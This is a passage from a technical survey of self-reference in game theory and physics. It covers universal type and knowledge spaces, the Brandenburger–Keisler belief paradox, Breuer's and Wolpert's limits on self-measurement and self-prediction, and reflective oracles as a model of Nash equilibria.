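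Smyth and Plotkin looked for initial solutions, and an initial solution maps into every other solution. The initial solution of T ≅ Δ(S × T) is the empty set, because if there are no types, there can be no beliefs about them. The final solution is the useful one because every other type space maps into it.

The equation for types is also a weaker requirement than the equation for agents. A contrarian rule would assign each type t a probability of 1 minus the probability that t assigns to itself. In the universal space, infinitely many types assign themselves probability 0, so the rule would assign each of them probability 1. These numbers add up to more than 1, so they are not a probability distribution, and T does not need a type that follows the rule. A space of agents that covers every continuous policy can't exclude contrarians for this reason, because the outputs of a policy do not have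 to add up to 1. The type space is complete for beliefs about other players, but this does not establish whether every way of responding to them belongs to an agent.

### Knowledge has no universal space

Economists also model players by what they know, without probabilities. In a knowledge space, each player divides the possible states into groups and knows only which group contains the true state. She knows an event if it holds throughout that group. Heifetz and Samet (1998), in *Knowledge Spaces with Arbitrarily High Rank*, proved that no universal knowledge space exists when there are at least two players and two states of nature. The unknown is something believed about here, as it is in the equation for types, so that role is not enough to guarantee a universal space.

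Their proof uses the rank of a space, which is the number of rounds of "Ann knows that Bob knows that…" it needs before further rounds add no new distinctions. The rank can be infinite, so Heifetz and Samet measure it in ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. The first infinite ordinal is ω, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on up to ω + ω and beyond. A map that preserves knowledge cannot take a space to one of lower rank, so a universal space would need a rank at least as high as that of every other space. But they construct a space for each rank, and there is no highest rank, so no space can be universal.

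Their construction involves a coin toss and two players. Each player has a record of sobriety, a sequence of the letters S (sober) and D (drunk).

- S in place 0 means that the player knows how the coin landed.
- S in place n + 1 means that the player knows which letter the other has in place n.
- Every record eventually turns into an unbroken run of Ds, which may begin at an even or an odd place.
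- S in place ω means that the player knows whether the other's run began at an even or an odd place.

The letters in the finite places don't determine the answer to the question in place ω. Once Ann's run of Ds has begun, she can no longer tell when Bob is sober, so for all she knows his run could start at any later place, even or odd. Her letter in place ω therefore adds new information. Bob may or may not know that letter, and place ω + 1 concerns whether he does. The same argument applies at every later ordinal of this kind, so the hierarchy never ends.

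Heifetz and Samet trace the difference between knowledge and probability to continuity. Suppose Ann knows that roadworks will end some day, but there is no particular day by which she knows they will be over. Her knowledge of the limit, "they will end", does not follow from what she knows about the separate days. Ordinary probabilities are continuous, so if she is certain that the roadworks will end, the probability that they end within n days approaches 1 as n grows, and there is some day by which she thinks them 99 percent likely to be over. Beliefs of finite order therefore determine all those of infinite order, and the rank of a probabilistic type space never exceeds ω. Scott-continuity similarly determines a function's value at a limit from its values at the approximations.

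Meier (2006), in *Finitely additive beliefs and universal type spaces*, examined probabilities without this continuity, which add up correctly only for finitely many events at a time. No universal space exists if players must have beliefs about every subset of the space, as a version of the sober–drunk example again shows. A universal space does exist if players assign probabilities only to events that meet a fixed limit on measurability.

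A modeler can also limit the depth of knowledge in advance. In *Hierarchies of knowledge*, Heifetz and Samet (1999) construct a standard space for each ordinal. Every knowledge space without duplicate states fits inside one of these, and the knowledge space's rank determines how long the hierarchy must be.

### A belief that Ann cannot have

A less ambitious model would cover only the beliefs that players can state. *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games* (Brandenburger and Keisler, 2006) showed that this is also impossible if players can use all of first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "or", "not", "every" and "some".

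Their belief models have one set of states for Ann and another for Bob. For each of Ann's states x, the model specifies which of Bob's states she considers possible, and it does the same for each of Bob's states. Let P be a set of Bob's states.

- Ann *believes* P at x if every state she considers possible is in P.
- Ann *assumes* P at x if the states she considers possible are exactly those in P.

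Ann assumes that Bob takes the coast road if she considers possible all the states in which he does, and no others. She then also believes it, along with everything that follows from it, such as that he takes one road or the other. At each state she has many beliefs but only one assumption, her strongest belief. Brandenburger and Keisler call a model complete for a language if, for every statement in the language that is true of some state of one player, the other player assumes it in some state.

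Now consider this sentence:

*Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.*

A contradiction follows if Ann believes that Bob assumes that she believes his assumption is wrong. If she does believe his assumption is wrong, then what she takes Bob to assume is true, so in her view his assumption is right. If she doesn't, then what she takes him to assume is false, so in her view his assumption is wrong. Both cases contradict their starting point, so Ann cannot have this combination of beliefs.

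The formal version of "Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong" is a statement D about Ann's states. D is true of x if every state of Bob that Ann considers possible at x is one in which Bob rules out x. Brandenburger and Keisler prove that every belief model has a gap at one of six statements, meaning that the statement is true of some state but the other player never assumes it:

1. a statement that is always true
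2. Bob rules out nothing
3. Ann believes that Bob rules out nothing
4. Bob believes that Ann believes that Bob rules out nothing
5. Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong
6. Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong

The first four statements ensure that D is true of at least one state. This matters because completeness does not require anyone to assume something impossible. If the model has no gap at those four or at D, the sentence about Ann and Bob produces a gap at the last statement.

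Counting alone gives a weaker result. If Ann has n states and Bob has m, each can assume every nonempty set of the other's states only if n ≥ 2ᵐ − 1 and m ≥ 2ⁿ − 1, which requires that each have exactly one state. Cantor's theorem extends this conclusion to infinite models. But an ordinary language has only countably many statements, so counting can't show that an infinite model must omit one of them. Complete models are easy to build if the language does not mention beliefs.

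The paradox depends on both "assumes" and the presence of two players. Suppose Ann has one type for each of Bob's states, each type considers only that state possible, and the same holds for Bob. Ann can then *believe* any nonempty set of Bob's states by being certain of one of its members, and no paradox arises. One can also make Ann's side complete on its own by giving her a type for every nonempty set of Bob's states. The paradox arises when both sides must be complete at once.

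Brandenburger and Keisler see the theorem as a limit on game theory. An analyst who describes a game in first-order logic has no obvious reason to deny the players the same language. But players who have it can think about statements they can't assume. Some explanations of backward induction, in which players reason from the end of a game to its beginning, rely on complete models and must therefore restrict the language.

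*The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2026) links the paradox to G. E. Moore's sentence "It is raining but I don't believe it", which can be true even though nobody can sensibly believe it. Since Ann can never believe that Bob assumes D, the statement "Bob assumes D" is equivalent to "Bob assumes D and Ann does not believe that he does".

### Lawvere's argument with two players

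Abramsky and Zvesper found a positive result inside the paradox. Let p be a statement about Ann's states, and suppose that at some state x₀ she believes that Bob assumes p. More precisely, suppose that

- Bob assumes p at every state that Ann considers possible at x₀, and
- she considers at least one state of Bob possible.

Let q(x) be the statement that, at x, Ann considers possible some state y at which Bob considers x possible. The first step is to show that p(x₀) and q(x₀) are equivalent.

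Suppose p(x₀) is true. Choose a state y that Ann considers possible at x₀. At y Bob assumes p, so he considers possible every state where p is true, including x₀. Hence q(x₀) is true. Conversely, suppose q(x₀) is true. Then there is a state y that Ann considers possible at x₀, and at y Bob considers x₀ possible. At y Bob considers possible only states where p is true, so p(x₀) is true.

Now let O be any operation that turns statements into statements, such as "not", and choose

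p(x) = O(q(x)).

This definition does not mention x₀, so it is not circular. If Ann can believe that Bob assumes this p, then there is an x₀ with

q(x₀) ⇔ p(x₀) = O(q(x₀)),

and q(x₀) is a fixed point of O. When O is "not", p is Brandenburger and Keisler's D. No statement is equivalent to its own negation, so Ann cannot believe that Bob assumes D.

The argument can be connected to Lawvere's theorem through a table whose rows and columns are both Ann's states. The cell in row x and column x′ is marked if Ann, at x, considers possible a state of Bob at which he considers x′ possible. The two conditions make row x₀ agree with p in every column, and q holds at x exactly when the diagonal cell for x is marked. Bob's states are neither rows nor columns of this table, and the rest of the argument is Lawvere's proof.

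The reduction also works for longer chains. If Ann believes that Carol believes that Bob assumes something about Ann, we can combine all three sets of beliefs into a single table of Ann's states, provided nobody in the chain rules out everything. Only the last link has to be an assumption. With a single player there are no earlier links, and completeness for assumptions is exactly the condition in Lawvere's theorem.

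### Three models that avoid the paradox

The argument needs p to be something that Bob can assume. Abramsky and Zvesper therefore look for types that satisfy

T_a ≅ P(S_b × T_b) and T_b ≅ P(S_a × T_a),

where S_a and S_b are the players' strategies and P(X) contains only some of the subsets of X. Any solution is complete for the sets in P, because each such set is the assumption of exactly one type. They find final coalgebras of this kind in three settings.

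| Setting | Sets that a player can assume | Stages needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sets | Sets with fewer than κ elements, for a fixed κ | More than ω; ω + ω even for finite sets |
| Stone spaces | Closed sets | ω |
| Algebraic lattices | Members of a powerdomain | ω |

For ordinary sets, the stages continue past ω because the limit of the first ω stages contains types that list more possibilities at each stage. If only finite sets are permitted, none of them matches such a type, and removing all these types takes another ω stages. In the general construction, κ is an inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size so large that a set with fewer than κ elements also has fewer than κ subsets. This ensures that statements of the form "Ann believes P" stay within the bound. But the set of all Bob's states is never within the bound, so Ann cannot assume the trivial statement that Bob is in some state,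 and the gap is at the first of Brandenburger and Keisler's six statements.

Stone spaces are compact spaces in which yes-or-no questions can separate any two points. The infinite logs of Bob's daily routes form one, where two logs are close if they first differ only after many days. A set is closed if it contains every point that its members approach. The set of logs Ann considers possible must be closed, so she can assume that Bob takes the coast every day, but she can't assume exactly that he takes the highway at least once. Logs whose first highway day comes later and later approach the log with no highway day, so if she considers all of them possible, she must consider that log possible too.

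Brandenburger and Keisler had already built a similar model, in which each type is an infinite sequence of zeros and ones and several types may share an assumption. Players can assume any satisfiable statement built with "and", "or", "every", "some", "believes" and "assumes", but the language has no "not". The language can express q, the statement that Ann considers possible a state at which Bob considers her state possible, but it can't express D, the negation of q. Abramsky and Zvesper's model with Stone spaces allows the same constructions and gives each assumption exactly one type.

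An algebraic lattice is a domain in which every collection of elements has a least upper bound and every element is the limit of the finite pieces of information below it. Two kinds of powerdomain consist of subsets of the lattice. Each member of the lower powerdomain is a subset that contains everything below each of its elements and the limits of its directed subsets. Each member of the upper powerdomain is a compact subset that contains everything above each of its elements.

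The logs of the third section become such a lattice if one adds a greatest element. Ann cannot assume that Bob's log is exactly ch in either the lower or the upper powerdomain. The nearest assumption in the lower powerdomain is that his log is ch, c or empty. In the upper powerdomain, it is that his log begins with ch and may continue in any way. The same logical constructions are available as in the other models, but one must sometimes enlarge the resulting set upward or downward to fit the order.

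### Beliefs about oneself

These models describe players' beliefs about each other's beliefs in detail, but a player's beliefs about herself are a side issue. Harsanyi assumes that all players know their own types. Heifetz and Samet call this condition "self consciousness", and their measure-theoretic construction requires each type to give probability 1 to itself. They remark that dropping the condition would change only a few lines of the paper. A model can also leave a player's own type out of her beliefs, as in the table for Ann and Bob. In a knowledge space, the groups of states guarantee that a player always knows what she knows and is never wrong about it.

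A player therefore cannot be mistaken or uncertain about her own type. Her beliefs can still refer to her indirectly, through what others believe about her. For instance, A1 knows that she is A1 but is certain that Bob gives probability 0.5 to her being A2. The belief that Brandenburger and Keisler rule out also refers to Ann indirectly, through Bob's assumption about her.

They leave direct beliefs about oneself out of their basic models and show that adding them does not remove the gap. Such beliefs are also limited by a version of Russell's paradox, with "considers possible" in place of membership. Suppose Ann could consider her own states possible or impossible, and in some state x assumed exactly the states in which she rules out the state she is in. In x, she would then consider x possible if and only if she ruled it out.

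The models also leave out a player's predictions of her own actions. Brandenburger and Keisler define a state as a strategy together with a type, and what a player considers possible depends only on her type. Ann can have the same type in two states but take the coast road in one and the highway in the other. Her type determines what she expects Bob to do and what she expects him to expect of her, but not which road she will take.

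## Physical limits on self-measurement and self-prediction, 1995–2008

Players in a type space can hold infinite hierarchies of beliefs without any account of where they store them, but a physical observer has to store what it knows in its own parts, which make up only some of the world. In *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, Breuer (1995) proved that such an observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains it. In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) proved a limit on self-prediction that would apply even to an observer as large as the universe.

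### A lamp that is part of its world

Suppose an engineer wires a roadside lamp to come on when the road jams. The lamp is the observer, and it has two states, on or off. The world consists of the lamp and the road, which is either jammed or clear, so the world has four states.

| | Road clear | Road jammed |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp off | a | b |
| Lamp on | c | d |

The restriction map r takes each state of the world to the observer's state in it. Here it sends a and b to "off", and c and d to "on". Breuer's theorem assumes that the world contains something besides the observer, meaning that at least two different world states, s and s′, have the same restriction, r(s) = r(s′).

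Whatever the observer registers at a given moment is part of its own state at that moment, so its reading of the world is g(r(s)) for some function g. If r(s) = r(s′), the reading is the same in s and s′. The lamp's reading therefore cannot differ between a and b, whatever g is.

Adding more lamps would not help, because ten lamps have 1,024 states, while ten lamps and a road have 2,048. With infinitely many states, counting is no longer enough, and the argument depends on the assumption about restrictions. For example, an observer consisting of the even-numbered entries of an infinite log has as many possible states as the whole log, but two logs that differ only in an odd-numbered entry leave it in the same state.

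The proof uses no law of motion, and the theorem covers classical and quantum systems, whether they evolve deterministically or at random. It also matters when an observer studies something outside itself. If the measurement changes the observer appreciably, *Quantum Measurement Problem and Systems Selfdescription in Operators Algebras Formalism* treats the observer and the object as one larger system, so the observer is part of the system it measures.

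The consequences for quantum mechanics are less settled. *Subjective decoherence in quantum measurements* (1996) concludes that an apparatus cannot determine whether the joint state of itself and the object it measures contains interference terms, which distinguish a superposition from ordinary uncertainty between alternatives. *Quantum measurements, Information, and Dual States Representations* replies that an observer can examine a series of measurements event by event, and so obtain some information that statistics over the whole series leave out.

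### Coarse models, regular worlds and late answers

Few purposes require an observer to distinguish every state. *Actual Physics, Observation, and Quantum Theory* (2025) points out that nobody will ever determine the exact state of even a box of gas, because it has too many parts and is too delicate. Predicting the movements of large bodies doesn't require that much detail, just as a driver can find out whether the road is jammed without knowing the position of each car.

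Regularities in the world can also make Breuer's assumption false. If the lamp's wiring never fails, states b and c never occur, and the lamp's state determines the state of the whole world. But the lamp provides no evidence that the wiring works, because a broken lamp in state b is off, just like a working lamp in state a. In *The View from Within*, Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves (2026) call this kind of background knowledge non-empirical. A record gives information about an object only to someone who already knows how the measurement works and which states the equipment could have started in.

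A world can even contain a full statement of its own rules. *The expressiveness of quasiperiodic and minimal shifts of finite type* (2018) constructs sets of tiles with this property, using the same technique that lets a program contain its own source code. The tiles form large blocks that fit together just as the individual tiles do, and a program inside each block uses its own text to enforce this. The blocks form larger blocks in turn, without end. Each block therefore contains the rules for the entire plane, though not the arrangement of the tiles elsewhere.

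This example weakens a common version of the size objection, that a model of the world would have to contain a model of itself, which would contain another model, and so on. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) uses this regress to argue that nobody inside a universe can simulate it, however powerful their computers are. A short rule can describe infinitely many levels at once, though the regress is still a serious obstacle to a simulation that stores every detail separately and keeps pace with the original.

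An observer can also record the past more completely than the present. Suppose a second lamp is certain to be off at noon and comes on shortly afterwards if the road was jammed at noon. If the first lamp has not changed, the two lamps now show the complete state of the world at noon, including their own. They do not show its present state, because the road may have cleared since. This works only because the second lamp was spare memory in a known state.

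Gonda and colleagues found a related difference between past and present in a model of classical particles, where the observer is a set of particles that measures a separate object. An observer whose record is its own full state can learn the object's entire past state by swapping states with it, but the swap erases that state from the object. If the measurement must be repeatable, meaning that an immediate second measurement gives the same result, how much the observer can learn depends on what it knows about the initial state of its equipment. With no such knowledge it learns nothing, with partial knowledge it can learn at most half of the object's variables (for instance, the positions but not the momenta), and with complete knowledge it can learn them all.

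### A question about one's own answer

Wolpert's result still holds with a bigger memory, a more regular world or a longer delay. He starts from the set U of all physically possible histories of the universe and defines an inference device as a pair of functions on U.

- The setup function gives the device's configuration in each history, including any question someone has put to it.
- The conclusion function gives its answer, yes or no. Each answer occurs in at least one history.

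Let Γ be a quantity with at least two possible values, such as the state of the road at noon. A device *infers* Γ if, for every value γ, some setup guarantees a correct answer to "Is Γ equal to γ?" The setup must occur in at least one history, and in every history where it occurs, the device's conclusion must be yes if Γ = γ and no otherwise.

The smallest example in Wolpert (2017), *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, has three histories. The version below uses the road as the quantity.

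| History | Setup | Conclusion | Road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | yes | clear |
| 2 | B | no | clear |
| 3 | A | no | jammed |

Setup A guarantees a correct answer to "Is the road clear?" Setup B guarantees a correct answer to "Is the road jammed?", but only because B never occurs when the road is jammed. Under Wolpert's definition, the device therefore infers the state of the road, even though nothing in setup B checks it. Wolpert chose a broad definition because anything impossible under it is also impossible under any stricter one.

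Every device still fails on some quantity, such as its own conclusion. Let Γ be that conclusion, and suppose the device is asked, "Is your answer no?" To be correct, it would have to answer yes exactly when its answer is no. No history satisfies this, so no setup guarantees a correct answer. In the table, all three conclusions are wrong answers to this question.

The same problem can arise with a question about the future. Suppose a computer in a deterministic universe will display yes or no at 11 o'clock, and let H be the set of all states the universe could be in at noon if the computer displays yes. If someone asks the computer at 10 o'clock whether the universe will be outside H at noon, its answer will be wrong whether it displays yes or no. Unlimited computing power would not help, and neither would a program that already contained the correct answer. Adding a second computer to supervise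 the first would not help either, because the same argument applies to the two together.

### Two devices that try to infer each other

A different device may be able to infer what the first one cannot. Wolpert's second result concerns whether two devices can each infer what the other cannot. It assumes that the devices are *setup distinguishable*, meaning that for every setup x₁ of one and x₂ of the other, at least one history contains both. Choosing a setup for one device then never limits the choice for the other. The condition does not require this independence of their conclusions.

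Two setup-distinguishable devices cannot infer each other. Suppose Alice's and Bob's devices could. Alice's device would have a setup that correctly answers "Is Bob's answer yes?", so its answer would match Bob's in every history with that setup. Bob's device would have a setup that correctly answers "Is Alice's answer no?", so the two answers would differ in every history with that setup. Because the devices are setup-distinguishable, some history contains both setups, and in it the answers would have to both match and differ.

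Mutual inference is possible when the two devices are not independent. Suppose a single switch sets up both devices, so that their answers always agree in one position and always disagree in the other. Each device can then correctly answer both questions about the other.

Wolpert shows that three devices can infer one another in a circle, the first inferring the second, the second the third and the third the first, even if every pair is setup distinguishable. Each device can have a setup that makes its answer match the next device's answer or one that reverses it. The answers around the circle are consistent if the number of reversals is even. Any two devices can therefore have any combination of setups, as long as the third has the setup that makes the number even. The circle is impossible if every combination of all three setups can occur, because some combinations have an odd number of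 reversals.

Wolpert also defines *strong inference*, in which one device can put another into any chosen setup and correctly answer either question about the other's conclusion. Two devices cannot strongly infer each other, whether or not they are independent, so a universe contains at most one device that strongly infers all the others. Wolpert jokingly suggests the name "monotheism theorem" for his results on this subject.

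### Size and self-reference

Breuer's proof relies on the observer leaving something out, without using negation, whereas Wolpert's uses negation and allows his device to include every part of the universe. For every quantity, however many values it has, some device infers it, because the device has to answer only one yes-or-no question at a time. *Information Systems Self-description and Quantum Measurement Problem* reports that people often compare the incompleteness of self-description to Gödel's theorem. The comparison fits Wolpert's argument better than Breuer's.

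Breuer assumes that the observed system contains more than the observer, which is false when an observer studies only itself. For this case, Aerts (2005), in *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, uses a diagonal argument to show that any observer has some definite yes-or-no property that it cannot observe perfectly, so it cannot perfectly observe its own state.

A counting argument applies again in Wolpert's theory when a device must also represent the question it is answering. If the device can consider k questions and give either of two answers to each, there are 2k combinations of question and answer. Asking about each combination would take 2k questions, but the device has only k. A device with finitely many questions therefore cannot even ask everything about its own questions and answers.

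Wolpert's argument requires a yes or a no, so giving no answer is one way to avoid its conclusion, as it was for the forecaster. *Self-Reference and Relative Incompleteness* (2026) considers evaluators that may give no answer but never give a wrong one. Such an evaluator must leave a question like "Is your answer no?" undecided.

Random answers are another way around the limit, but they are right only on average, like the forecast of one half for the contrarian driver. Wolpert also studied how accurate two devices can be about each other when histories have probabilities. He scored each device's accuracy on the two questions, using the best setup for each question, and averaged the results. A device that is always right scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0. If the devices' setups are statistically independent and each setup has two equally likely values, the product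 of the two scores is at most 1/4. Both devices can score 1/2 by answering one question perfectly and the other at chance. His formula also implies that if one device is always right about the other, the other does no better than chance.

### What a finite stage can represent

Each element of a reflexive domain such as Scott's D∞ is an infinite sequence, and a physical agent can generally store only a finite part of it. In the construction that starts from two elements, storing any element takes two bits for D₁, four for D₂ and 17 for D₃, whose elements are functions on D₂. An agent therefore needs 17 bits to store a policy for responding to agents that it describes in only four bits, and it must also describe itself in four bits when it responds to itself.

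The projection from one stage to the previous one loses information in the same way as Breuer's restriction map. For example, five elements of D₂ project to E, so an agent that stores only E cannot tell them apart. However, under the order, E can be read as "at least this much information", and in that sense it is correct about all five. Applying stored approximations to each other also gives correct but incomplete results, because xₙ₊₁(yₙ) ⊑ x(y).

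The identity function is an example of an element that can act on itself. Its sequence of approximations begins ⊥, E, NEA. Applying E to ⊥ gives ⊥, which contains no information about the result. Applying NEA to E gives E, which is correct but incomplete, because the identity function applied to itself is the identity function. More memory gives a better approximation, but at every finite stage the self-description is one level coarser than the policy that uses it.

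The identity function also has a short definition, so a program can compute as many of its stages as needed. Regularity helps here as it does with the tiles. But D∞ has uncountably many elements and there are only countably many programs, so most elements have no such program. A finite stage can represent at most a coarse version of a world that contains it, including a coarse version of the agent. Wolpert's question, like Russell's paradox, has the value ⊥ in the domain.

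### How far the theorems limit self-knowledge

Wolpert writes that "in a limited sense" Laplace was wrong to claim that someone with enough knowledge of the present could predict the future without error. *Science of Chaos or Chaos in Science?* objects to this kind of reading, because Laplace said that people would always remain infinitely far from the intelligence he imagined. *Against free will in the contemporary natural sciences* (2016) interprets that intelligence as a way to express determinism, which does not imply that anyone can make the predictions. Wolpert's theorem rules out an infallible predictor inside the universe, but it does not apply to an intelligence outside the universe, and it is compatible with determinism.

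Another objection is that the question "Is your answer no?" is contrived. A driver who says which road she will take tomorrow is predicting an action, and Wolpert's argument is a problem for her only if the action depends on the prediction in a way that makes it false. In 1960 Donald MacKay made the stronger claim that a prediction about a person's future cannot account for the effect of that person learning it. Wolpert replies that control engineering refutes this. The navigation service is another counterexample, because its forecast of 0.6 comes true after drivers have reacted to it.

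If the device only had to answer "Is your answer yes?", either answer would be right. Wolpert requires it to be able to answer "Is your answer no?" as well, arguing that anyone who knows something can answer arbitrary questions about it. He uses the same requirement to deny that a rock on the moon knows whether it is in sunlight, even though its temperature depends on the sunlight. His theory does allow a person to say no and then truthfully report having said no, because it treats the same system at a later time as a different device.

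Breuer's theorem is relevant to ordinary self-knowledge because it applies to coarse distinctions, such as whether a lamp is working, as well as to the state of every atom in an agent's body. If a fault leaves an agent's memory in exactly the state that a correct observation would have produced, the agent cannot detect the fault from its memory alone.

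## Reflective oracles, 2015

A device that answers at random can get around Wolpert's limit on average. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) used this idea to build a model of computation in which programs can reason about worlds that contain them. They wanted a game theory that treats players as an ordinary part of the world. The usual description of a game starts with a list of its players, even though real players are physical objects like rocks or clouds.

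### Two programs that try to predict each other

Their example is Matching Pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails, and the first wins a dollar if the choices match, the second if they differ. Suppose both players are ordinary deterministic programs with unlimited time and each other's source code. If the first is going to play heads and the second can predict this, the second plays tails. But if the first can predict that, it plays tails too. Whatever they choose, at least one program must have failed to predict the other correctly.

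If each program tries to predict the other by running it, the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and neither finishes. A halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any ordinary program stops, does not solve this. It lets a program predict ordinary programs, but the opponent also has a halting oracle, and the oracle does not cover programs that use it.

Classical game theory avoids the problem by using mixed strategies, which assign a probability to each action. In the only Nash equilibrium of Matching Pennies, both players choose heads with probability one half. However, the theory assumes these strategies rather than deriving them from programs that run inside the world.

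### What a reflective oracle answers

A probabilistic oracle machine is a program that can toss coins and consult an oracle O. It queries O with a program M and a rational number p between 0 and 1 to learn, roughly, whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. M may itself consult O. The oracle always answers 1 (yes) or 0 (no), and its answer may be random.

Take first the programs that stop with probability 1 and output either 0 or 1. Let P(M) be the probability that M outputs 1 when it runs with O. The oracle is reflective if, for every such M and every p:

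- when P(M) > p, it always answers 1
- when P(M) < p, it always answers 0
- when P(M) = p, it may answer 1 with any probability from 0 to 1.

P(M) can depend on the oracle's own answers, so a reflective oracle is a kind of fixed point.

Each call to the oracle is independent, even if a program repeats a query. Otherwise, a player in Matching Pennies could make the same query as its opponent, get the same answer, and so learn the opponent's choice and win every time. With independent answers, the player learns only the probabilities of the opponent's choices.

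The definition also extends to programs that may run forever. Suppose M outputs 1 with probability 0.2, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never stops. The oracle must answer 1 when p is below 0.2 and 0 when p is above 0.5. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) allows any answers in between. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) and *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) require a single cutoff q, with the answer 1 below it and 0 above it. The oracle then answers as if M always stopped and output 1 with probability q, although M runs forever 30 percent of the time.

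A program can find q to any precision by binary search. It queries the oracle at 1/2, then at 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, halving the remaining interval with each query.

### The contrarian program

Now let M be a program that asks the oracle whether M outputs 1 with probability above one half, and then does the opposite:

M = 1 − O(M, 1/2).

M can get its own source code by quining. If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, M outputs 1 with probability 1 − x.

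| Probability that the oracle answers 1 | Probability that M outputs 1 | Answer that the definition requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | either |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

A yes-or-no oracle can only use the top or bottom row, and both rows require the opposite of the answer the oracle gives. The value of x in the middle row is the only consistent one, so every reflective oracle answers this query at random, yes half the time and no half the time, as Leike and colleagues point out.

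The oracle still gives definite information about M. It always answers yes at a threshold of 0.49 and no at 0.51. But these answers, like the forecast of one half for the contrarian driver, do not reveal M's next output.

The oracle and the program can return 1 with different probabilities. A contrarian that uses a threshold of 0.3 outputs 1 with probability 0.3, while the oracle answers 1 to its query with probability 0.7.

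A program might also test whether the oracle is randomizing by making the same query about itself twice. Different answers show that the program's probability of outputting 1 is exactly at the threshold. Suppose it queries the oracle twice with a threshold of one half, then outputs 0 if both answers are 1, and 1 otherwise. If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − x². This equals one half when x = 1/√2, or about 0.71, so the oracle can still be consistent by answering 1 with that probability.

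A program with an oracle can also closely approximate one of the policies that continuity excludes, "take the highway exactly when the other driver is more likely than not to take the coast". The program asks the oracle whether the other driver's probability of taking the coast exceeds one half, and takes the highway if the answer is yes. It can differ from the policy only when the probability is exactly one half, because it may then take either road.

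### Why a reflective oracle exists

A single oracle has to be consistent about every program at once. The proof that one exists uses Shizuo Kakutani's theorem about functions whose values are sets. Let A be a nonempty, compact and convex set, where convex means that A contains the line segment between any two of its points. Let f send each x in A to a nonempty, closed and convex subset f(x) of A. Suppose f also has a closed graph, meaning that if xₙ approaches x, yₙ approaches y, and each yₙ is in f(xₙ), then y is in f(x). Then some x in A satisfies x ∈ f(x).

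Simon's pencil drawing shows why sets help. If all drivers switch roads at a forecast of 0.5, the graph of their reaction drops from 1 to 0 there, and the pencil has to leave the paper. If any share of the drivers may take the road at exactly 0.5, a vertical line fills the gap and crosses the diagonal. The third condition in the definition of a reflective oracle adds the same kind of vertical line.

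In the proof, a candidate consists of two lists of numbers between 0 and 1. The first gives, for each query, the probability that the oracle answers 1. The second gives, for each program M, a supposed probability e(M) that M outputs 1. The two lists may disagree at first. The function f maps each candidate to the set of its permitted corrections, which follow two rules.

- The corrected oracle answers 1 to the query (M, p) if e(M) > p and 0 if e(M) < p. If they are equal, it may answer 1 with any probability.
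- The corrected value of e(M) comes from running M for one step. If M stops with output 1 or 0, that is the new value. Otherwise M, together with the contents of its memory, has turned into another program N, and the new value is the old e(N). If the step is a coin toss or a call to the oracle, the new value is the average over the two possible programs, weighted by the probabilities of the toss or of the old oracle's answers.

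The candidates form a convex set, which is compact by Tychonoff's theorem. Each number's permitted values are either a single point or the whole interval from 0 to 1, so f(x) is convex. To show that the graph of f is closed, suppose a sequence of candidates converges to one in which e(M) > p. From some point on, e(M) > p in the sequence too, so the corrected oracles answer 1, and so does their limit. The other conditions on corrections are equations between continuous quantities, so they also hold in the limit.

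An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem now gives a candidate that is one of its own permitted corrections. *Multibit reflective oracles* (Fallenstein, 2015) had used the same argument for oracles that answer questions about longer outputs.

For this candidate, running M for any number of steps leaves e(M) unchanged, because running it for one step does. As more runs of M finish, their actual outputs account for more of e(M). In the limit, e(M) is at least the probability that M outputs 1 and at most the probability that it does not output 0. If M is certain to stop with one of these outputs, both bounds equal P(M), and the rule for corrected answers becomes the definition of a reflective oracle.

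Unlike Scott's construction, the proof gives no procedure for reaching the fixed point. Repeatedly correcting the oracle's answers may never settle them. For example, if the oracle starts by always answering 1 about the contrarian program, its answers eventually have to change to 0, then back to 1, and so on.

### Nash equilibria as oracle answers

Suppose Ann and Bob each choose a road, and each prefers the coast road if the other doesn't take it. The table gives Ann's payoff first.

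| | Bob takes the coast | Bob takes the highway |
|---|---|---|
| Ann takes the coast | 0, 0 | 1, ¼ |
| Ann takes the highway | ¼, 1 | ¼, ¼ |

Fallenstein and colleagues describe agents that make such choices with a single query. Ann has an auxiliary program E that gets Bob's choice from the oracle and calculates d, her payoff on the coast minus her payoff on the highway. E then outputs 1 with probability (d + 1)/2, which is 3/8 if Bob takes the coast and 7/8 if he takes the highway. If Bob takes the coast with probability q, E outputs 1 with probability 7/8 − q/2, which exceeds 1/2 exactly when the coast is better for Ann on average. Ann therefore queries the oracle about (E, 1/2) and takes the coast if it returns 1.

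Bob does the same with his own auxiliary program, so each driver's choice is an answer from the oracle. Three pairs of answers are consistent.

| Ann's probability of taking the coast | Bob's probability of taking the coast | Average payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1, ¼ |
| 0 | 1 | ¼, 1 |
| ¾ | ¾ | ¼, ¼ |

These are exactly the Nash equilibria of the game. In the last row, both auxiliary programs output 1 with probability one half, so the oracle may randomize. Each driver takes the coast with probability ¾, but neither chooses that probability. Ann would do just as well on average with any other, but hers must be ¾ to make the other driver indifferent.

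Fallenstein and colleagues prove this in general. The oracle's answers to the players' queries meet the definition if and only if the resulting strategies form a Nash equilibrium, and every Nash equilibrium comes from some reflective oracle. Players with more than two actions can compare them one pair at a time.

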